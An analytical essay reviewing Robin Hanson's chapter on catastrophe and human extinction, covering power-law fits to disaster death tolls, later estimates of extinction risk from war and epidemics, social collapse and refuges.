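# Robin Hanson's "Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction"

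## What does the chapter argue, and what is a power law?

In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, asks whether the danger from disasters lies mainly in the many small ones or the few enormous ones. He concludes that most of the expected deaths from wars, earthquakes, hurricanes and plagues come from the largest events, which would kill a large fraction of everyone alive. He thinks many of those deaths would result from social collapse, by which he means a fall in a society's productivity out of proportion to the disruption that triggered it. He also proposes stocked and protected refuges where a small group could survive a disaster and the collapse after it, to keep some near-extinctions from becoming extinctions.

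Hanson's draft is dated August 2007. It was published the next year as chapter 17 of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), an Oxford University Press collection. Most of the later chapters cover a single hazard each, such as asteroids, pandemics or nuclear war, but Hanson's covers many kinds of hazard. He also gave a half-hour talk with the same title (2008) at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The chapter is fifteen pages long with one graph, and Hanson ends by calling it "a very crude and initial analysis" that someone might usefully redo with more care and better numbers.

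### The power law

Many familiar quantities stay close to a typical value, but others vary widely. The physicist M. E. J. Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest man on record was less than five times as tall as the shortest, while New York has at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest American town. Disaster death tolls are more like town populations than heights. Most deadly floods kill a few people, but occasionally one kills thousands.

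A power law is one description of such lopsided quantities. Hanson writes it as

P(S > s) = k s^(−α)

The left side is the chance that a disaster with severity S greater than a threshold s happens within a short period. Severity can mean deaths, energy released, money lost or area affected. The constant k sets how common this kind of disaster is. The exponent α, which Hanson calls the "power", sets how fast the chance falls as the threshold rises. In his figures, wars and earthquakes have the same α for deaths, 0.41, but earthquakes that kill a given number of people are a third as frequent as wars that do, so the two differ only in k.

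If the threshold rises tenfold, the chance of exceeding it drops to about 39 percent of its previous value when α is 0.41, and to about 4 percent when α is 1.4. For a given α, the drop is the same whether the threshold goes from a hundred deaths to a thousand or from ten million to a hundred million. This regularity encourages researchers to extrapolate by fitting the curve to recorded disasters and then reading off the chance of one much larger than any of them.

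*Scaling Laws for Natural Disaster Fatalities* (Nishenko and Barton, 1995), which Hanson cites, does this for the United States. By its curves, a flood that kills at least ten people happens about every six months, and one that kills a thousand about every 250 years. For hurricanes, the same death tolls occur once in two years and once in sixteen. A hundredfold rise in deaths therefore makes floods 500 times rarer but hurricanes only 8 times rarer. Above around a hundred deaths per event, hurricanes are more frequent than floods.

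Hanson's α is a cumulative exponent, since it describes the chance of *exceeding* a size. Most later papers report the density exponent, which describes the chance of a size close to some value x and is larger by one. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), for example, states the law for wars as the probability that a war kills x people. Hanson's α of 1.4 for terrorism comes from *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007), which fitted attacks since 1968 that killed at least twelve people and found a density proportional to x^(−2.38). Adding up that density over every size above s gives a chance proportional to s^(−1.38), and Hanson rounds 1.38 to 1.4.

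The extra 1 in the density exponent comes from the width of the size bands. Attacks that kill between 2s and 4s people are rarer than attacks that kill between s and 2s by a factor of 2^1.38. The upper band is also twice as wide, so the number of attacks per unit of size falls by a factor of 2^2.38. Confusing the two exponents can reverse the chapter's conclusion. Hanson's α of 0.41 for wars corresponds to a density exponent of 1.41, and a reader who mistook 1.41 for α would group wars with floods and tornadoes, for which very large events hardly matter.

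### Why an exponent of one is the dividing line

Disasters can be sorted by death toll into bands that double in size, such as 1,000 to 2,000 deaths, then 2,000 to 4,000. Under the power law, each band has 2^(−α) times as many events as the band below, and each event kills twice as many people on average. The expected deaths in a band are therefore 2^(1−α) times those in the band below.

At α = 1 that factor is 1, and every band contributes equally. Hanson's example is earthquake energy, where α is about one. Quakes between E and 2E are half as common as quakes between E/2 and E, but each releases twice as much energy, so the two groups release the same total. Each doubling contributes about 1.5 times as many expected deaths as the one before it at α = 0.41, and about 0.76 times as many at α = 1.4. Over ten doublings, from roughly a thousand deaths to roughly a million, a band's contribution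 grows about sixtyfold at α = 0.41 and shrinks to a sixteenth at α = 1.4.

For any α of 1 or less, the sum over ever larger bands grows without limit. Newman explains that such a distribution has no finite mean, and that the average of the events seen so far is a poor guide to the next batch because a single huge event can dominate it. In *War Size Distribution*, González-Val (2014) similarly concludes from war exponents below 1 that the largest conflicts largely determine the average loss.

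A disaster cannot kill more people than exist. If the power law with α = 0.41 holds up to the world's population and then stops, the share of expected deaths from events that kill more than a fraction f of humanity is very nearly 1 − f^(1−α). For a tenth of humanity, this is 1 − 0.1^0.59, or about 74 percent. Events that kill more than half of humanity account for about 34 percent. (If disasters that the power law would place above the world's population are counted as killing everyone, rather than excluded, the 74 percent becomes 89.) The same calculation for terrorism, with α = 1.4 and a power law that starts at twelve deaths, gives less than a tenth of one percent of expected deaths from attacks that kill more than a tenth of humanity.

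The 74 percent figure for expected deaths is entirely an extrapolation, because the curve has no data points for wars that kill a tenth of the world's population. No modern war has come close to that. By Newman's figures, battle deaths in the First and Second World Wars were 1.4 and 1.1 percent of the combined populations of the countries that fought.

### Hanson's exponents

Hanson took the exponents from published studies. He assumed that they are reliable and that the future repeats the past. The last column of the table gives the factor 2^(1−α) for each exponent.

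| Disaster | Measure of severity | α | Expected harm in each doubling, relative to the doubling before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windstorms | energy | 12 | 0.0005 |
| Tornadoes | deaths | 1.4 | 0.76 |
| Terrorist attacks | deaths | 1.4 | 0.76 |
| Floods | deaths | 1.35 | 0.78 |
| Hurricanes | deaths | 0.58 | 1.34 |
| Earthquakes | deaths | 0.41 | 1.51 |
| Wars | deaths | 0.41 | 1.51 |
| Plagues | deaths | 0.26 | 1.67 |

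Hanson sets windstorms aside, worries "only somewhat" about floods, tornadoes and terrorism, and worries more about the rest. The windstorm figure measures energy, so it can't be compared directly with the others. The plague figure comes from whooping cough and measles. The values for floods, tornadoes, hurricanes and earthquakes agree with the slopes that Nishenko and Barton found for American deaths between 1900 and 1990, which were 1.3 to 1.4 for floods and tornadoes and 0.4 to 0.6 for hurricanes and earthquakes. Deaths in one country over 90 years are a narrower base than labels like "floods" suggest.

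### The argument

The chapter does not number its steps, but the case comes down to five premises:

1. For many kinds of disaster, severity follows a power law, and it goes on doing so for events much larger than any on record.
2. Where α is below 1, the largest events hold most of the expected harm.
3. Social collapse multiplies the deaths that a large disruption causes directly.
4. How close a disaster can bring humanity to the extinction line without crossing it depends on how much people vary in their resistance to it.
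5. Where people vary a lot, refuges may be worth building.

The claim about the largest events follows by arithmetic if the power law extends far enough. The claim about collapse does not, and Hanson introduces it by comparing collapse to a fall on a flight of stairs. A person climbs carefully because the first slip may cause a second, and the whole fall is what breaks the neck. Hanson also finds a hint of collapse in the exponents. He writes that they tend to be higher for energy than for money, and higher for money than for deaths, so losses grow faster than disturbances. He says that this may reflect collapse but need not.

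The hint is weak. For earthquakes, Hanson's exponents are 1 for energy and 0.41 for both money and deaths. For hurricanes, they are about 1 for energy, 0.98 for money and 0.58 for deaths. Neither kind of disaster shows the full descending order, since the exponent falls between energy and money for earthquakes but mainly between money and deaths for hurricanes. A large earthquake could also kill out of proportion to its energy because it reached a crowded city, without any collapse of institutions.

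The last two premises concern only extinction. If people hardly differ in what they can survive, a disaster of a given strength leaves either many survivors or none, so there is little point in preparing for a handful. If they differ widely, because some live far away or have stockpiles or better health, a disaster might leave close to the number of people needed to start again, and a refuge could save enough people to reach it. Someone could reject these two premises and still accept everything Hanson says about large wars, because his case for attending to them needs only the first two.

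### What follows for policy

Hanson argues that if people are willing to spend anything on preventing or preparing for low-exponent disasters, they should spend the most on the largest ones. If only the number of deaths mattered, he adds, people should worry most about events that kill about half of humanity, since death tolls of 99 percent and 99.9 percent hardly differ. He gives extinction extra weight because it would also prevent all future generations.

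Preparing for small disasters can work against preparing for large ones. The standard advice in a tall building is to stay put during a small fire, but this is bad advice in a large one, as many people in the World Trade Center learned. Letting more nations have nuclear weapons can discourage small wars while encouraging large ones. Hanson suspects that political systems reward preparation for common disasters at the expense of those with the greatest expected damage.

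Hanson makes an exception for wars and plagues. Large ones often begin as small ones that go wrong, so stopping the small ones may be the best way to stop the large ones. Wars and plagues are two of the four disasters in the table with low exponents, and plagues have the lowest exponent of all. Most of the expected deaths from both are still in the largest events, but the power law is no longer a guide to where to spend the money. A health agency that put out every small outbreak would be following Hanson's advice. Among the disasters in the table, the rule of spending on the largest events still applies without exception only to earthquakes and hurricanes, which nobody can stop while they are small.

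Using expected harm to decide how much to spend also requires some idea of how much harm a given sum would prevent, which the power law cannot provide. A dollar might prevent far more harm when spent on common floods than on a war that kills a billion people, even if the war accounts for more of the expected deaths. Hanson partly concedes this. He writes that large disasters are too rare for track records to be of much use in judging whether a proposed safeguard would work.

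Hanson is open about the limits of the power law, the weakest part of his argument. He says the exponents can only be known to apply within the range of sizes in the data. Other researchers dispute how far power laws extend and whether they are the right curve at all. The main alternative he mentions is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of severity follows a bell curve. Over a limited range it can look just like a power law, but its tail, which holds the rare, very large events, falls faster. Hanson doesn't try to settle the dispute and treats the power law as a "reference case". A disaster deserves less worry than he suggests if its giant versions are rarer than the power law implies, and more if they are more common.

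Clauset, Shalizi and Newman's *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2007), which he cites for the dispute, takes the stricter view that researchers can rarely if ever be certain that a quantity follows a power law, and can usually say only that their observations are consistent with one. Nishenko and Barton expected the curve for earthquakes to end somewhere, at the latest when a single quake kills everyone in the region at risk.

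## Do disaster death tolls follow power laws?

Anyone can fit a power law to a list of death tolls, whatever process produced them, though it is harder to show that the power law describes them better than another curve would. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, and researchers often took a roughly straight plot as enough evidence of one. But in the 2007 paper that Hanson cites for the dispute over power laws, Clauset and colleagues drew a hundred numbers each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three plots looked roughly straight.

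### How to test a fit

Their own method begins by throwing data away. Few real quantities follow a power law down to the smallest events, so the method looks for the threshold x_min above which the data lie closest to one and ignores everything below it. Maximum likelihood then picks the exponent that makes the remaining data most probable. In Hanson's notation, with n events of sizes x₁ to xₙ above the threshold, the formula is

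α = n / [ln(x₁/x_min) + ln(x₂/x_min) + … + ln(xₙ/x_min)]

The estimate of α is one divided by the average logarithm of the events' sizes, measured in multiples of the threshold, so it is lower when the events spread further above the threshold.

The formula gives an answer even when the data don't follow a power law, so the researcher also checks the fit by measuring the largest gap between the data and the fitted curve. The researcher then generates thousands of artificial data sets from that curve and measures the same gap in each. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets that fit worse than the real one. A p-value of 0.1 or less is evidence against the power law, but a higher one doesn't prove that the data follow it, because samples of a hundred or fewer observations from lognormal and exponential distributions usually passed the test too.

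The last step compares the power law with its rivals by calculating which curve makes the data more probable and whether the difference could be due to chance. Of 24 data sets that people had claimed follow power laws, 17 passed the second step. The power law also beat every rival for only one of them, the word frequencies in *Moby Dick*.

War was among the 17. The data covered 115 wars between 1816 and 1980, measured by battle deaths per 10,000 people in the warring countries, and 70 of them were above the threshold. The power law passed with a p-value of 0.20 and fit clearly better than the exponential. It fit slightly worse than the lognormal, but chance could easily produce a difference that small. Clauset and colleagues therefore had no reason to prefer or reject the power law for wars. They got the same result for terrorist attacks.

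The choice of curve hardly matters within the range of the data, but beyond that range, according to the 2007 paper, two curves that fit equally well can give enormously different answers. A lognormal distribution behaves like a power law whose exponent rises with the size of the event. The largest events dominate when the exponent is below 1. If it is 0.5 for wars that kill about 50,000 people and rises by 0.2 with every tenfold increase in deaths, it passes 1 at about 16 million deaths, close to the battle deaths of the Second World War. Wars that kill more than a tenth of humanity account for about a tenth of expected deaths under this made-up curve, but two thirds under a power law with an exponent of 0.53.

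### Wars

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* applied the same method to the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The best-fitting threshold was 7,061 battle deaths. Only 51 of the wars reached it, and the smaller wars did not follow the same power law. For those 51, the density exponent is 1.53 ± 0.07, so Hanson's α is 0.53, more than six standard errors below 1. The p-value is 0.78, so the test does not reject a power law. The 2007 paper's estimate, 0.7 ± 0.2, was less precise and on its own would make an α of 1 hard to exclude.

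Six papers and one book fit power laws to battle deaths, with density exponents from 1.35 to 1.74. Hanson's α is the density exponent minus 1, so these fits put it between 0.35 and 0.74, with an average of 0.60. His own value, 0.41, is toward the low end.

Longer records also give a low exponent. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) uses data on 565 conflicts since the year 1 that killed more than 3,000 people, including civil wars and the mass killings of Stalin's and Mao's regimes. Its estimates convert to an α between 0.63 and 0.67. Ancient death tolls are unreliable. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China supposedly killed 13 million people, but the true number could be a tenth of that, since the census may have shrunk partly because there were fewer tax collectors to take it. To account for such errors, Cirillo and Taleb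 redrew their data 100,000 times, and α was 1 or above in fewer than one in 200 of the samples. The evidence for a low exponent for war looks solid, although the shape of the curve remains uncertain.

A known mechanism would make the shape easier to trust. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) divided each year's battle deaths by the previous year's for conflicts between 1946 and 2008. Tenfold rises were about as common as tenfold falls. Each further year of fighting carried roughly a 10 percent risk that the killing would double and a 1 percent risk that it would rise tenfold or more. Civil wars with more than about 500 deaths a year tended to shrink the next year, but large wars between states were as likely to grow as to shrink.

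Simulations built from these yearly changes reproduced the sizes of interstate wars since 1823, while simulations without escalation produced too few large ones. The interstate group had only 22 conflicts, so the simulations used the yearly changes of civil wars, multiplied the starting death tolls by 20 and, in the version that fitted best, let the fighting escalate twice a year. These adjustments make the match less impressive, but it does show that escalation could produce the observed curve.

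The finding does support Hanson's exception for wars, that the way to stop large ones may be to stop small ones, because large wars mostly became large by escalating, not by starting with intense fighting or lasting unusually long. The 2025 paper suggests that civil wars may shrink because one country has only so many people and soldiers. A war that had already drawn in most of the world would run into the same limit, so the curve might bend there.

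All these fits assume that the process behind wars stays the same. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* tested this by simulating histories in which that process never changes, and found that the relative peace since 1945 is not unusual among them. The same model gives a 43 percent chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War. But the test could have missed a real decline in the risk of large wars, because the post-war pattern would have to last about another hundred years before anyone could tell it from luck.

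### Natural disasters and epidemics

Hanson's exponents for earthquakes and hurricanes match American records from one century. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti (2016), in *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, used a worldwide database covering 1900 to 2013. Their exponents, converted to Hanson's α, are 0.51 for earthquakes, 0.65 for storms and 0.48 for all disasters together. They did not compare the power law with a lognormal, so their results are stronger evidence for low exponents than for a power law.

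Hanson's figure for epidemics, 0.26, is the least secure number in his table. It comes from a 1997 paper by Rhodes, Jensen and Anderson on common childhood infections in a small, isolated island population, and it describes how many people caught the disease in each outbreak, not how many died. Such outbreaks are a poor guide to how many people a new disease might kill worldwide.

Two later papers based their estimates on deaths. In *Tail risk of contagious diseases* (2020), Cirillo and Taleb studied 72 epidemics from antiquity onward, and their estimate converts to an α of about 0.6. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani and colleagues used records since 1600 and got about 0.7, but this figure is not strictly comparable because they measured deaths per year as a share of world population. Both values are far above 0.26 but below 1.

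The table shows how the newer exponents change the share of expected deaths that comes from events killing more than a tenth of humanity, again assuming a power law that stops at the world's population.

| Disaster | Hanson's α | Later α | Share with Hanson's α | Share with later α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wars | 0.41 | 0.35 to 0.74 | 74% | 45 to 78% |
| Epidemics | 0.26 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 82% | 50 to 60% |
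| Earthquakes | 0.41 | 0.51 | 74% | 68% |
| Storms | 0.58 | 0.65 | 62% | 55% |

The shares mostly fall, but they stay large. For earthquakes and storms, the last two columns describe events that cannot happen. Hanson includes earthquakes among the disasters that could "kill most people on Earth", but an earthquake kills people only in the region that it shakes or floods. The 912 earthquakes in Chatterjee and Chakrabarti's data killed about 2.6 million people in total over more than a century, and a single earthquake would have to kill more than a thousand times that number to wipe out half of humanity. A low exponent still means that the worst earthquakes account for most earthquake deaths, but it gives no reason to think that earthquakes threaten the species.

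Some of these curves also bend when events are measured physically. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (Corral and González, 2018) used one method to fit the sizes of several kinds of natural event. Tropical cyclones and rainfall followed a power law only over a limited range. Earthquakes worldwide needed two power laws joined together, and a lognormal cut off at one end described wildfires better than a power law did. Only fireballs from space and Californian earthquakes followed a single power law up to the largest events in the data. The Californian result is disputed, because the 2007 paper by Clauset and colleagues rejected a pure power law for earthquakes there and favoured one whose tail falls off faster. That paper used the height of the ground motion in an older set of records, and the choice of measure may explain some of the difference.

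These sizes are measured in energy, area or rainfall, and deaths also depend on how many people are in the way. A moderate storm over a crowded delta can kill more people than a huge one at sea. But a limit on how far a storm can reach also limits how many people it can kill. Wars and epidemics can spread from country to country, so extrapolating their death tolls to the whole world is at least conceivable.

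### Beyond the largest war on record

In *Only the Dead*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a power law to war sizes. Under this fit, any new war has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming at least twice as deadly as the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people. If a new war starts every two years, the chance that one kills everyone by 2100 is about 1.2 percent. A war that kills everyone is about 240 times the size of one twice as deadly as the Second World War but only 17 times less likely, as an α of about one half implies. The researcher Stephen Clare used these numbers, allowed for the possibility that war has become rarer since 1945, and put the risk of an extinction-level war this century at just under 1 percent.

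A power law has no upper limit, so it makes the step from 8 billion deaths to 80 billion as likely as the step from 800 million to 8 billion, even though 80 billion far exceeds the world's population. Death tolls may also stop following a power law well before they reach the world's population. Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky argued in 2004 that very large wars are rarer than a power law implies, because public pressure to stop grows as more people are drawn in and a war on that scale becomes too complicated to run. Modern weapons weaken the second argument, since a few people can launch many missiles.

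Cirillo and Taleb build the ceiling into the calculation. They replace each death toll Y with

Z = L − H ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)]

where H is the world's population, then 7.2 billion, and L is the smallest toll they count. For wars of ordinary size this changes almost nothing, and 73 million deaths become about 73.4 million. Near the ceiling it stretches the scale without limit. Half of humanity becomes 5 billion, and 99.9 percent becomes about 50 billion. Z can therefore follow a power-law tail with no upper limit, and converting the results back gives death tolls that never exceed the population.

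The ceiling also makes the average toll finite. After scaling the death tolls of past wars up to today's population, Cirillo and Taleb put the average toll of conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths at about 37 million, roughly twice the average of the recorded ones. Their estimate is higher because it includes giant wars that are possible under their curve but have not yet happened. The ceiling rules out impossible death tolls, but the shape of the tail below it is still an assumption. On their curve, a war that kills 99.9 percent of humanity is about a quarter as likely as one that kills half. There are no data to test that ratio, since the largest conflict in their records, the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, killed an estimated 19 percent of the world's population over several decades.

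Vasco Grilo tested how much the choice of curve matters. He took combatant deaths in each year from 1816 to 2014 as a share of world population, kept the worst tenth of the years, and fitted 111 kinds of distribution to them. A power law gave an annual extinction risk of 0.0122 percent, close to the 0.0124 percent implied by Clare's estimate. A generalised Pareto distribution, a broader family that includes the power law and curves with a maximum size, gave exactly zero. The median estimate from the hundred best-fitting curves was about 6 in 100 trillion. Grilo concluded from the historical record that extinction through war is astronomically unlikely. He ran a similar analysis on conflicts from 1400 to 2000 in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*

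Clare accepted that his own figure was probably too high, but thought Grilo's was far too low. Grilo's figure amounts to one extinction-level war in nearly 16 trillion years, in a world with more than 12,000 nuclear warheads and a war in Ukraine involving one of the states that own them. Clare took a number that small as a sign that something had gone wrong in the model. Grilo answered that people have poor intuitions about tiny probabilities, and that his figure was a starting point based only on history, which evidence about weapons could raise. He also objected that the power law implies that if a year of war kills a tenth of humanity, there is about a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. Clare granted that this might make his estimate ten times too high.

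Clare's argument is stronger because the curves are based on so little data. The worst tenth of the years comprises about twenty, in which combatant deaths ranged from 0.015 to 0.15 percent of the world's population. If half of all war deaths are combatants, extinction would require combatant deaths more than 300 times the top of that range. Nearly all of Grilo's curves fit those twenty years well, but they give annual extinction risks from zero to more than 1 percent. The mean risk across the hundred curves is 0.13 percent a year, about twenty billion times the median.

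Grilo preferred the median because a few extreme curves can dominate a mean. But when nobody knows which curve is right, the overall risk is at least the risk under the power law multiplied by the chance that the power law is right. Even a 1 percent chance that it holds all the way to extinction gives a risk of about one in a million per year. To get Grilo's number, that chance would have to be about one in two billion, and twenty years of data cannot justify so much confidence that the power law fails. Clauset, who read Grilo's draft, warned against treating any such estimate as accurate this far into the tail.

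Past deaths can also be the wrong evidence for estimating a risk. One critic of Grilo's method noted that applying it to asteroid deaths over the past 200 years would make an impact that kills a billion people look practically impossible. Astronomers can tell that it isn't, because they can study asteroids directly.

Nuclear war may be a similar case. A commenter on Hanson's blog objected that a nuclear war, once begun, may be far more likely to be huge than a power law implies. In the wars used to fit the curves, armies had to raise, arm and move more soldiers to kill more people, and the fighting could stop at many points. The warheads for a large nuclear war already exist, and their owners could use hundreds of them within hours. There might then be many wars with small death tolls, a few with enormous ones and not many in between.

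We can't confirm or rule out such a cluster from the historical record, because there has been no war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. The distribution of war sizes appears to have been stable since 1823 despite enormous changes in weapons, which counts a little against the idea that technology reshapes the curve. But if the commenter is right, the largest wars account for an even greater share of expected war deaths than Hanson calculated, and an exponent fitted to past wars is the wrong way to estimate those deaths. The estimate would have to start from the chance of a nuclear war and the number of warheads each side would fire.

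## How could a disaster lead to extinction, and would refuges help?

A war kills some people directly, and others die afterwards because farms, hospitals and courts have stopped working. Hanson's explanation of such a collapse starts with four kinds of capital, or things that help people produce more: natural capital such as soil, physical capital such as machines, human capital such as skills, and social capital, meaning the ways people coordinate, from households to governments. The value of each kind depends on the others. For example, a nuclear engineer's skills may be worth millions in a rich country and nothing in a poor one. A disaster can therefore make a society much poorer by breaking up useful combinations of capital, even if most of the parts survive.

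### How a society collapses

Modern production needs electricity, water, transport, medicine and many other services at once, and a long failure of any of them can cause the others to fail. Regions also specialise, so damage in one can halt work in another.

A crisis also throws capital out of balance. After a hurricane, petrol, wood and fresh water are suddenly worth far more, and whoever happens to own them gets rich. Other people resent this. Some steal, and many oppose the higher prices that would ration scarce goods.

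Cooperation weakens when people care less about the future. People usually keep their word partly because cheating would damage their reputation, but reputation matters less to someone who may not live through the month. In Hanson's example, a judge whose life is in danger takes a bribe. Thieves then expect to escape punishment, and owners stop investing in anything a thief could take.

Leaders also become hard to believe. They have a reason to play down a disaster, because alarm could make the collapse worse. People know this and discount what leaders say, even when it is true, so they act on the little information they have themselves and coordinate less.

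The evidence is strongest for interdependence. In a study of collapse and extinction, Luisa Rodriguez describes an experiment in which participants ran an imaginary power company serving ten cities. Some could shift spare power between cities, which is efficient in normal times, but their systems were 35 times more likely to fail in all ten cities at once. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Japan lost about 30 percent of its industrial capacity in the Second World War but about 80 percent of its production. The Allied blockade explains some of that gap, but a factory idled by a lack of materials is the kind of loss Hanson has in mind.

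However, sociologists find that people tend to help each other after disasters and that looting is uncommon. Rodriguez notes, though, that these people could expect outside help, unlike survivors of a worldwide collapse. She expects those survivors to fight over the remaining food.

It is also unclear how large a shock would have to be to cause a collapse. A commenter on Rodriguez's study argued that even a pandemic that killed half of humanity would not do so, because the survivors would need half as much food and could work the best half of the land. The Black Death did not reduce food production per survivor. Another commenter replied that workers would stay home if a disease were that deadly, so the power and water systems would fail even though nothing had damaged them.

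### Do the exponents show collapse?

Hanson sees a statistical hint of collapse in earthquakes, which have an exponent of 1 for energy but 0.41 for deaths. If deaths depended only on energy, they would have to rise as energy to the power of 1/0.41, or about 2.4, so an earthquake with ten times the energy would kill about 275 times as many people.

Crowding on the scale of American cities, the obvious rival explanation, is not enough to produce the exponent of 0.41 for earthquake deaths. *Large Variance and Fat Tail of Damage by Natural Disaster* (Jo and Ko, 2018) models disasters that cross a map of unevenly spread people and harm a fixed share of everyone in their path. The tail of the damage usually has the exponent of the disaster sizes or of the population sizes, whichever is lower. In Hanson's notation, the exponent for American city populations is 1.37, and he puts the exponent for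 the area that an earthquake disrupts at 1, so the model would give deaths an exponent of about 1. Something else must make large earthquakes deadlier, perhaps that buildings which survive moderate shaking fall down in stronger shaking.

Collapse is unlikely to be that something. The 0.41 exponent matches American earthquake deaths between 1900 and 1990, and no earthquake in those years made American society collapse. Jo and Ko also found exponents for American tornadoes that convert to about 1 for deaths and injuries and 0.5 for damage to property and crops, the reverse of the order Hanson describes. The argument for collapse therefore has to depend on the mechanism and on history.

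### The hard and soft cutoffs

Hanson separates a disaster's severity, S, which follows the power law, from the number of people who die, D. This keeps D from exceeding T, the world's population before the disaster.

Under a hard cutoff, deaths equal severity until everyone is dead:

D = min(T, S)

(The chapter prints max instead of min, which would make the smallest disaster kill everyone.) This formula assumes that people hardly differ in what they can survive. In Hanson's example, which uses the frequency of wars, the formula gives extinction roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, about seven times the rate implied by Braumoeller's later fit.

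The soft cutoff is

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

The number of survivors, T − D, is then T²/(S + T). When S equals T, the disaster kills half of humanity instead of all of it. Once S is much larger than T, about T²/S people survive, so a disaster ten times as severe leaves about a tenth as many survivors. This formula assumes that people differ widely in what they can survive.

Hanson assumes that humanity dies out if fewer than 100 people remain close enough together to form a community. He chose that number because groups of about 70 seem to have founded the populations of Polynesia and the Americas. He thinks humanity might need many thousands of survivors if they were scattered around the world and unable to meet.

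If T is 6.6 billion, roughly the world's population when Hanson wrote, a disaster leaves fewer than 100 survivors only if S exceeds T²/100, which is 66 million times T. With α at 0.41, S is about 1,600 times (66 million to the power of 0.41) less likely to exceed that level than to reach T. So if the chance of S reaching T is 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of fewer than 100 survivors is about 1 in 1.6 million a year.

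| Chance per year | Hard cutoff | Soft cutoff, recalculated | Soft cutoff, as Hanson prints it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 survivors | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| No survivors | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10.6 million | less than 1 in 3 million |

Both of Hanson's printed figures for the soft cutoff would be right if the chance of S reaching T were about 1 in 300 a year, so he may have used a higher rate for them than the one in his text.

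He also overstates how much it helps to need fewer survivors. Halving the threshold does lower the rate of extinction by a quarter, as he writes, since 2^(−0.41) is 0.75. But lowering it from 1,000 people to 10 divides the rate by 100^0.41, or 6.6, not by fifty as he writes. Multiplying the world population by a hundred would come closer, dividing the rate by 44, because the number of survivors grows with the square of T.

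These slips matter much less than the choice of cutoff, which changes the chance of extinction 500-fold in Hanson's figures and 1,600-fold in the corrected ones. Even social collapse matters less than the cutoff. In Hanson's graph, only one in fifty survivors of a near-extinction disaster also survives the collapse that follows. If all of them did, the risk of extinction under the soft cutoff would fall only about fivefold.

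No disaster has come close enough to killing everyone to show which cutoff is right. Hanson's evidence for the soft one is a study of bacteria and spores under extreme shock pressures, a very different case from people in a war. History at least shows that resistance can vary. *Divergent demographic responses to the Kikai-Akahoya volcanic catastrophe in mid-Holocene Japan* describes a huge eruption that emptied much of southern and central Kyushu, while populations in northern Kyushu and elsewhere in Japan changed differently. Distance from the volcano probably protected many of those people, but a worldwide disaster would leave fewer places far enough away.

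Earthquakes provide a rough check on the hard cutoff, under which they would wipe out humanity about once in 3,000 years, a third as often as wars. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that all natural causes together have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any year. A power law that runs to a hard cutoff therefore cannot be right for earthquakes. The check doesn't extend to wars, since modern weapons have existed for less than a century. The paper also repeats a warning that the long survival record doesn't account for how fragile modern civilisation may be.

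### A hundred people in a mine

Hanson imagines a refuge as hidden rooms deep in a mine, with supplies, a way to watch the surface and a door that desperate people outside cannot open. If a hundred people had too little genetic diversity, a sperm bank might supply the rest. He suggests that better technology for storing genes could reduce the required number of survivors to one fertile woman.

Hanson would give some of the places in a refuge to practising hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, because a hundred people cannot run an industrial society and their machines would soon break. Residents could take turns in the refuge and otherwise live simply in a protected region to keep up their skills. He would also test the plan by isolating people near a refuge for long periods to see whether they could return to such a life. He expects humanity to recover its present numbers and productivity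 within 20,000 years, and cares much less about how long this takes than about whether it happens.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), which models civilisations that collapse and recover, gives Hanson's priorities some support. How much of its technology a civilisation kept through a collapse had a negligible effect on the results. But how fast it used up resources had one of the largest effects, whereas Hanson expects past depletion to make little difference to a recovery.

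Refuges matter in Hanson's framework only if the cutoff is soft. The chance that a war leaves between 1 and 10,000 people alive is about 1 in 1.6 billion a year under the hard cutoff and about 1 in 250,000 a year under the soft one.

But people may vary little in their resistance to a disaster simply because nobody has built any protection against it. A refuge that could withstand the disaster would create that variation, and could save the species even though the cutoff had been hard before. Whether refuges would help depends on whether any could withstand the disaster and whether people outside would survive without one.

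### Would the survivors die out?

Rodriguez considered whether a collapse would kill all the survivors of a catastrophe within about a generation. Her worst case is a war with nuclear and biological weapons that kills 99.99 percent of people, destroys infrastructure and cools the climate. About 800,000 people survive, and she thinks it fairly unlikely that they would die out.

Survivors would start with the supplies everyone else left behind. These would last billions of people a year at most, but they would last 800,000 people for decades if nothing spoiled, and probably for over a decade even with spoilage. That would give survivors time to learn to farm and fish. Learning to live off the land is not easy, and more than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for thousands of years. Rodriguez answers that survivors would have tools and survival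 manuals that the explorers lacked, and that between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming.

Her main argument is that the survivors would live in many separate groups. If 800,000 people formed 800 groups of 1,000, and each group had a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance of all of them dying out would be 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000, the chance would be 45 percent, though she considers a 99 percent failure rate too pessimistic for groups that large.

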